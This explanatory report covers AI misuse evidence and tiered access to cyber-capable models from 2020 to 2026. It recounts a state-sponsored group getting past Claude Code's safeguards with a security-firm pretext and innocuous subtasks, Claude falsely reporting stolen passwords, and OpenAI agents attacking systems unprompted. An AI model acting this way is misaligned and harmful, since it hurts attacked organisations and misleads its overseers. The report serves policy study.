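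The number of users caught is a poor guide to the harm. In this example, the better filter cuts the extra frauds from 800 to 200 but raises the number of users caught from 1,600 to 1,900. Open weights lead to the most harm, even though the developer catches no users.

The product is crude because it treats the factors as independent, when a spammer whom OpenAI bans may switch to an open model. It also uses an average uplift, which treats all harmful users alike. For a rare disaster such as an engineered pandemic, one capable group matters more than thousands of curious people.

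*N* has certainly grown. Tens of thousands of people had applied to use GPT-3 by September 2020. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. If only one in 100,000 of them meant harm (another invented figure), that would be 7,000 people. No developer can interview hundreds of millions of users, so preventing misuse now depends mostly on *u* and *s*.

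### The price of one per cent of Twitter

Price limits access too. In 2022 Cottier, who had estimated what it cost to copy GPT-3, also estimated the cost of a disinformation campaign that would produce as much text each day as 6.7 million tweets, or 1% of Twitter's output by his estimate. Generating that text with a downloaded copy of BLOOM on rented servers would cost $450 a day (90% range $240 to $720), he estimated, compared with about $5,100 (range $3,800 to $6,600) through GPT-3's API.

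The API cost $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, so $5,100 bought 255 million tokens, or about 38 for each tweet. One server running BLOOM could produce about 200 million tokens a day, so the propagandist would have needed two. Over a year, Cottier's estimates come to about $160,000 for BLOOM and $1.9 million for the API.

He assumed that the propagandist would rent the servers for at least three months and keep them busy, and that OpenAI would allow the campaign, though its rules forbade it. He acknowledged that he had not considered whether BLOOM wrote well enough for the campaign. A weaker model means worse messages or more human editing. He counted staff separately, at $250,000 for ten people over three months, which is more than the cost of a year of BLOOM's computing. He did not include the cost of the accounts needed to post the tweets.

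Estimates of this kind vary widely. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had estimated that generating the same volume of text would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with hundreds of copies of GPT-3 running continuously. Cottier's figure for BLOOM was around a hundredth of that, and the differences in assumptions he could identify explained only a factor of about 12.

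The price advantage of the downloaded model soon disappeared. In March 2023, 255 million tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo cost $510. In July 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini at $0.60 per million output tokens, which cut the cost of the day's tweets to $153, excluding prompts. Both models wrote much better than BLOOM. Downloading a model no longer saved a propagandist much money, but it still avoided refusals and monitoring.

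Publishing BLOOM's weights spared propagandists the expense of training their own model. Cottier estimated that training a copy of GPT-3 would have cost about 80 times as much as running BLOOM for a year.

### Where a campaign can fail

At 50 tweets a day from each account (an invented rate), 6.7 million tweets need 134,000 accounts. People also have to read the tweets and believe them. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, list four things that a propagandist needs, each of which gives somebody a chance to intervene:

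1. **A model that writes realistic text.** Developers could build models that keep closer to the facts, or plant traces in the training data that make the output detectable. Governments could restrict data collection or control access to AI chips.
2. **Reliable access to the model.** Companies that provide models could restrict their use, and developers could agree on norms for releasing them.
3. **A way to distribute the text.** Social media platforms could work with AI companies to identify machine-written posts, or require proof that a person is behind each account.
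4. **An audience that believes it.** Schools and other institutions could teach people to judge sources, and developers could offer tools that help readers check claims.

OpenAI's waiting list, reviews and quotas for GPT-3 all limited access to the model. Such controls offer little protection once somebody publishes a good enough model, and any further protection has to come from platforms and readers.

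Even when a model is closed, vetting its users can fail to prevent misuse. Governments and political parties increasingly hire marketing and public relations firms to run their campaigns. OpenAI would probably have approved many of these firms, since they also have plenty of legitimate uses for a language model.

Language models also make the third stage harder. Platforms often discover campaigns because many accounts post the same text, but a model can word every post differently. With an API, platforms can still ask the developer whether its model wrote a suspicious message. The developer has to agree to check, though, and it can't help if the text came from someone else's copy of the model.

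Goldstein and colleagues tested none of these measures. They drew on a workshop of 30 experts and warned that some options would need technical breakthroughs and others might be socially unacceptable or do more harm than good. The four stages still help in interpreting the later evidence, because they distinguish campaigns that could not obtain text from those that could not reach readers.

### Early tests of GPT-3

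Researchers can measure how much a model would help with misuse before any misuse happens, and several tried with GPT-3. OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model describes a test in which about 80 Americans judged whether news articles were written by a person or a machine. GPT-3 wrote its articles, each about 200 words long, from real headlines. Readers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With articles from a deliberately bad model, they were right 86% of the time.

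The GPT-2 surveys measured whether readers found a story credible, and this test measured whether they could tell who wrote it, but neither measured whether anyone changed their mind.

Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute, who had helped fine-tune GPT-2 on extremist writing, found that GPT-3 could produce such writing without fine-tuning. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), they gave it a few questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory with answers from a believer's point of view, and it answered further questions as a believer would. It could also imitate discussions on a far-right forum. McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried more about unregulated copies. Their experiments examined the model's output and did not show that it would radicalise anyone.

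Buchanan and colleagues tested GPT-3's messages in a public survey. People picked out the better messages, and respondents read five of them. Respondents who read messages against American sanctions on China were about twice as likely to oppose sanctions as those who read none. The survey measured opinions immediately afterwards, and because people selected the messages, it tested GPT-3 working with a human editor. Buchanan and colleagues therefore saw GPT-3 as a way for a propaganda team to write far more, without replacing the team.

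Goldstein and colleagues report a field experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the other half. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and equally often on others. GPT-3 wrote no better than the students, so it helps someone faking public opinion through the number of letters it can produce.

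### Persuasion in conversation

Models have since improved and can now respond to people's arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, either a model or a person, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

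One group of human persuaders consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies they argued for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2.

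Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still lost by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the model was held to a debater's length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of 294 words in under a second. Those limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

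In 2022 OpenAI found that limiting the length of GPT-3's output did little to reduce policy violations. The new result doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI counted how often people broke its rules, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each conversation changed someone's views. A limit on length and speed might make a propagandist's chatbot less persuasive without deterring anyone from building one. It would also inconvenience honest customers, and people running their own copy of a model could ignore it.

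In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. People who had talked to a model about the charity were no longer measurably more generous after four and a half months.

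This is a large gain for a campaign that would otherwise hire canvassers, but its value to a covert operation is less clear. The participants were volunteers in a paid study, whereas a propagandist has to find people willing to type to a stranger for 15 minutes, perhaps repeatedly as the effect wears off. All the models in the study were closed, and they argued for the positions the researchers assigned, so a propagandist who wants ordinary political arguments may not need an open model.

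### Biology on a screen and at the bench

Developers worry most about biological misuse because a single successful attack could kill many people. In biology, the measured uplift from using a model depends heavily on whether the task is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no chatbots.

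Four people in the group with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). In the cell culture task, however, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a novice with a model was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

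That range includes both no effect and a more than doubled success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

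The study is also weaker evidence about newer models than its publication date suggests. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' chats and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research institute. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original paper counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

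About 41% of the 29 people with a workable plan managed the manual part, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Bad advice from the models had held back many of the others. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. That removes one obstacle, but the 29 were probably among the more careful participants, so the rest might not have done as well even with correct advice. A new trial is needed to determine how much current models help.

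Novices gain much more on computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet across eight sets of such tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, reports that this one had 57 novices and used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These are from the same generation as the models in Hong's trial, so newer models can't explain the difference between the two results.

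Findings on written and digital work have changed quickly. A 2024 trial with 15 teams found no significant uplift, and neither did an Anthropic trial with 30 experts. In 2025, Anthropic tested how well people could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Scores were 1.7 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4 as without it, and 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4.

At least one developer has used such a trial to judge marginal risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares an early version of its model Beam with Kimi K3, which people could already download. Twenty participants used one model or the other to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one outlier distorted the averages. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison for a release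 decision, but a trial of 20 people is far too small to support that conclusion because it could easily miss a real effect.

### What OpenAI feared and what it found

Uplift tests measure how much a model could help someone with bad intentions, but not how many such people try to use one. The public depends mainly on the companies that run the models to report that.

By March 2022, OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content and for malware written with Codex, its model for programming. The cases it found included spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy.

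This shows that OpenAI's early list of risks was incomplete. It is much weaker evidence that propaganda was rare, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the stories in AI Dungeon but missed Liam Porr's blog, whose text did not look harmful. "Hundreds" is also hard to interpret without the number of users, which OpenAI did not give. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

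### Threat reports

From 2024, OpenAI published regular reports on accounts it had closed. In February that year, it described five groups linked to governments, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia, which it had identified with Microsoft's help. The groups had used its models to research targets, fix code and draft phishing messages. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 added little to what hackers could already do with other tools.

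In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None had found much of an audience, and OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some operators had posted the model's refusals along with its propaganda. The campaigns had plenty of text but failed at Goldstein's third and fourth stages, spreading the content and changing what people believe. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, and it still thought that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up old methods.

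Anthropic's 2025 reports describe a bigger change in hacking. In August, the company reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

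The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools. They told Claude it was working for a security company testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent on their own. Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit the flaws it found, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decisions in each attack. Claude also falsely claimed to have working passwords and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

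Three of the four factors appear in this case. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but this limit did not keep the group out. The uplift was mainly in labour, because a state-sponsored group could probably have attacked the same targets with more staff. Monitoring detected the group, but late. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims over the following ten days, but the group had already got into some of the networks.

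Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Their complaint matters because the account makes Claude look powerful and Anthropic's monitoring look good. But Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed at first, and it had little reason to invent that.

Bengio and colleagues see growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks, but it comes largely from AI companies' own analyses. For scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, they find that individual cases are well documented but data on how common or severe the harm is remain limited. The companies' threat reports also give limited evidence of how common or severe misuse is, because each company chooses which cases to publish, and an increase in published cases may reflect more misuse, more users or more investigators.

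### Misuse that no company sees

A threat report covers one company's services. When OpenAI closes an account, it can't tell whether the owner gave up, opened an account elsewhere or downloaded a model.

No one keeps a log of what people do with downloaded models, and known cases have often come from people who wanted attention or were making a point. Goldstein and colleagues mention a researcher who fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the message board 4chan, then used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there. They also describe a Harvard medical student who used GPT-2 in 2019 to submit fake public comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not distinguish his comments from real ones. Both men made public what they had done, which a government doing the same thing would not do.

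Investigators sometimes detect the use of an open model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used a language model to write its commands while it ran, and linked it to a Russian military hacking group. The model was an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the malware accessed it through Hugging Face's online service. If the attackers had used a model on their own server to write the commands in advance, the investigators would have found only ordinary malicious code.

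The public record therefore contains many cases of people misusing ChatGPT and Claude and few involving downloaded models. This would be so even if criminals preferred downloaded models, so the record can't show that closed models cause more harm or that open ones cause little.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of ending GPT-3's waiting list on misuse, and OpenAI's own records might not be enough to do so. OpenAI opened sign-up in all its supported countries on one day, so no similar group was still waiting for comparison. It published new content rules the same day and opened fine-tuning to every customer four weeks later. Its detectors were improving at the same time, which would have raised the number of violations it found even if people's behaviour had stayed the same.

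OpenAI could have learned more by admitting some people from the waitlist at random, without vetting, and comparing how often they and the vetted users broke the rules. It had tens of thousands of applicants, enough for a useful test. But the test would have measured only misuse through the API, and by the summer of 2021 people could download GPT-J instead of waiting for access.

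## Tiered access for models with dangerous cyber skills, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2022, developers could build on OpenAI's models without telling the company how they planned to use them. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to vet users again because their models had become good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. OpenAI had withheld the larger GPT-2 models from everyone, but under tiered access an AI company usually offers its newest model to the public, blocks most hacking work, and relaxes those limits for users it has checked.

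Checking the user makes sense here because the purpose of a request about hacking is often unclear from its wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A programmer would ask this to fix the code, but a thief who has copied the code can send the same words, so a filter that blocks the thief's request also blocks the programmer's.

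### Identity checks and trusted access

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. OpenAI did not relax any safeguards for organisations that passed the check.

OpenAI went further on 5 February 2026, when it launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It warned that these measures might also hinder legitimate security work. Individuals could reduce the interference by verifying their identity,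 and companies could request access for a whole team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme.

OpenAI expected other developers, including those that publish weights, to offer similar skills soon. It wanted defenders to have them first.

In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. It could also look for flaws in compiled software, the form in which companies usually ship programs, without seeing the source code. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued for clear criteria such as identity checks, because OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets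 to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying users.

An identity check is fairly objective, but it establishes only who someone is. The Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Claude in 2025 claimed in its prompts to work for a security company. Under trusted access, such a group would have to convince the developer as well as the model. But a government could set up a real company to do this, or steal the account of someone who had already passed the check.

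### What applicants show and what they get

OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

By the autumn, individuals who wanted Blue had to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept a login secret stored on a phone or in a password manager, because the secret has to stay on a device that nobody can copy. People who remove the key can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. The key makes it much harder to break into a trusted person's account, but it would not have stopped Liam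 Porr in 2020, because an approved user helped him willingly.

An administrator has to submit the organisation's application, which may have to describe its security skills, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. OpenAI then considers identity, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise not to decide centrally who may defend themselves, because a small hospital that wants to protect only itself strengthens the ecosystem less than a large security company does.

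The table gives the terms at the end of November 2026.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
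| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

Blue users get fewer refusals on older models, while the newest models require Red. This is a kind of staged release applied to safeguards. Relaxing safeguards on older models adds little risk if open-weight models are nearly as capable by then.

The gap between the tiers is very wide for some work. OpenAI tested its models on requests to chain exploits together, get around logins and gain higher privileges on a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95%. Blue is meant for other tasks, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, which this test didn't cover. But defenders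 sometimes need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and Blue gave them almost no help with that.

Approved users must switch Daybreak on, since it is off by default, and can use it only on systems they own or have permission to test. They can't offer it to their own customers, but OpenAI runs a separate programme for security companies that want to build its models into their products.

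### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had started with a much shorter list. On 7 April 2026 it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. According to Particle News, the model could find flaws and build working exploits with little human help, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public until the company had designed new safeguards.

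Anthropic instead offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations also got access. Fortune (2026) reported that partners would use the model for defensive work and share what they learned with the industry, and that the additional organisations could scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security.

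Anthropic hurried because it expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to less careful developers. Choosing the makers of widely used software was a sensible way to use a short head start, because if Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including companies Anthropic has never heard of. But Microsoft will not scan the billing software that a hospital commissioned for itself.

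By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, after several weeks of work with the existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The flaws found are good evidence that the programme was useful, but weaker evidence about whether it was safe to expand, because that depends on how well the partners protected their access and how quickly people fixed the flaws.

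### One model with two levels of safeguards

About nine weeks after introducing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). A small group of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5.

The next versions followed in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos requires approval through a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences.

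Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how this works in the versions Anthropic released in November. If someone asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit for a browser flaw, a classifier blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. For most biology research, the substitute is Opus 5. An approved organisation can send the exploit request to Mythos 5.2, whose safeguards allow more security work.

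This arrangement gives the public most of the benefits of a new model within weeks, and Anthropic can admit more defenders without training anything new. But the dangerous skills are now behind a filter on servers that the public uses every day. An outsider needs only a prompt that the filter misses to misuse Fable's underlying model, whereas misusing Mythos Preview required a partner's account or a stolen copy of the weights.

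Anthropic has also loosened the filter. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the filter has become better at recognising harmless requests. The fall in blocks doesn't show this by itself, because a filter that had become more lenient towards everybody would also block less. Testing the claim would require comparing the share of harmful requests that each version stops.

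Access to Mythos widened too. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, and customers of its business product can now use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code-scanning tool, without joining the programme. Like the narrow applications that OpenAI approved most readily in 2020, Claude Security limits what people can do with the model. This is not a complete safeguard, since attackers can also use a list of flaws in someone else's open-source code. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access for verified American public-sector teams through a government version of Amazon's cloud service.

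Some time after launching Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had to make the model unavailable and apologised to customers for the disruption. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records, under a heading about export controls being lifted, that the company later restored access for "a set of US organizations" once the US government had approved this. Export controls are laws that restrict which goods and technology foreigners may receive. No government had intervened in this way over GPT-3, and the intervention worked only because Anthropic had not published the model's weights.

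### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

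OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

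OpenAI began to release Astra two days later. The public version refused advanced hacking work, and only "alpha testers", whom Fortune (2026) described as a handful of partners, could use its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but did not name a date or a test result that would trigger it. By the end of November, Blue users could get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had Red. Most individual Blue users were therefore still waiting after almost three months. Meanwhile, on 5 November, OpenAI had launched a stronger specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a limited number of Red customers.

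OpenAI also refuses a broader range of requests from members of the public whose accounts it considers higher-risk. This creates another access tier, which OpenAI assigns without an application.

These refusals matter more when the public and the testers use the same model. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs its classifiers and account bans to catch what the model fails to refuse.

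OpenAI also worries that a model with these skills could attack something on its own initiative, which user tiers do not prevent. Its agents did this at Hugging Face in July 2026, with no customer involved. In a later test based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a suspicious task regardless of who started it, a protection that vetted users such as hospitals need as much as anyone else.

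Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A restricted release is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because developers also start small when they are short of computing capacity, as OpenAI was when it rationed GPT-4 in 2023, or when they want a few customers to find the faults first. With Mythos Preview and Astra, the developers described the ability that worried them and some of the tests behind their decisions, which gave outsiders some basis for challenging those decisions.

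### How the controls differ from those of 2020

OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 mainly by asking customers what they wanted to build, but it now asks more about who will use the model and how they protect their accounts.

| | GPT-3 in 2020 | OpenAI's Daybreak in 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer checks | The applicant's background and plans, then each application before launch | Identity, account security, intended security work | The organisation, its security and its purpose |
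| Who decides | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI, partly through automated checks | Anthropic, and for a time the US government |
| Evidence offered for widening access | Better safeguards and a low rate of misuse, without a figure | Results of tests on refusals and jailbreaks | Flaws found by partners, and fewer blocks with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust |
| Outside body's say | None | Outside testers look for weaknesses but do not decide on access | Outside testers examine the model; the government approved the return of Mythos 5 |

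The evidence has improved because OpenAI now publishes refusal rates for named models. Outsiders also play a bigger role. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, were among those that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Developers still choose which results to publish and what counts as good enough.

In 2020 a developer who passed OpenAI's review could open a GPT-3 application to the public, but Daybreak customers must keep the relaxed safeguards inside their own organisation unless they join the partner programme. This restriction avoids the problem OpenAI had with AI Dungeon, where people reached GPT-3 through another company's product. It also means small organisations without security staff may have to buy protection from one of OpenAI's partners, which include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike.

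### Cursor and the uses of revocable access

A developer can cut off a customer's access for business reasons as well as for safety. Cursor makes a program for writing code that uses models from several companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also owns the developer of the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's.

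Cursor's change of owner prompted the decision, not a newly discovered danger in the models. OpenAI may still have wanted to control its technology, since a customer as large as Cursor could collect enough output for distillation, which OpenAI had tried to limit since GPT-3. But protecting a model from a competitor is a different aim from protecting the public from hackers, even if the same controls serve both. Anthropic had taken a similar step in 2025, when it cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy it.

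Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Companies that build their defences around a restricted model now have to consider that they could lose access to it. If a bank relies on GPT-6 Cyber to find flaws and OpenAI withdraws it, the bank may have no substitute that is nearly as good. An open-weight model may be several months behind, but nobody can withdraw it because of a takeover.

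Commercial motives can also push a developer to admit more people than it should. Large companies pay the most for security tools, so a developer that wants their business has a reason to find that they meet its criteria. OpenAI's tests may still be right, but this motive makes it more important that somebody without a financial interest can check them.

### Complaints from defenders, researchers and other countries

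Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had trouble with refusals from the leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber and the two Daybreak tiers. But in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers said that the limits on the Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

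Their complaint is reasonable, at least for writing exploits, because an attacker with a weaker model that never refuses may get further than a defender with a stronger one that refuses 98% of the time. It is less convincing for reviewing code or analysing malware, where Blue gives defenders fewer refusals and models that are probably better than any they could download. When OpenAI announced Astra, it acknowledged that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it "ultimately intend[ed]", and said it would adjust them.

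Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have it as an exception. This affects many people who find security flaws, because they work alone and the models that write exploits are in Red. The restriction is easier to justify than refusing to let them use a model at all, because a company usually has more to lose if it abuses access, and its administrators can monitor colleagues. But a record of reporting flaws responsibly might be better evidence of someone's intentions than a job at a large firm.

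Mistakes are hard to correct. When verification fails, OpenAI may let people try again, but its support staff can't overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. A fault in OpenAI's process once led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told the people affected to apply again, without guaranteeing that it would accept them. In 2020 one researcher got off GPT-3's waiting list by complaining on Twitter, which was unfair to everyone else on the list. Automated checks with no appeal are also unfair, to the people they wrongly reject.

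Defenders need money as well as access, because searching for flaws with these models is expensive and volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, a hundred times the $10 million the company committed in February. The credits are for infrastructure operators, non-profits and open-source maintainers, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that submitting the form guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

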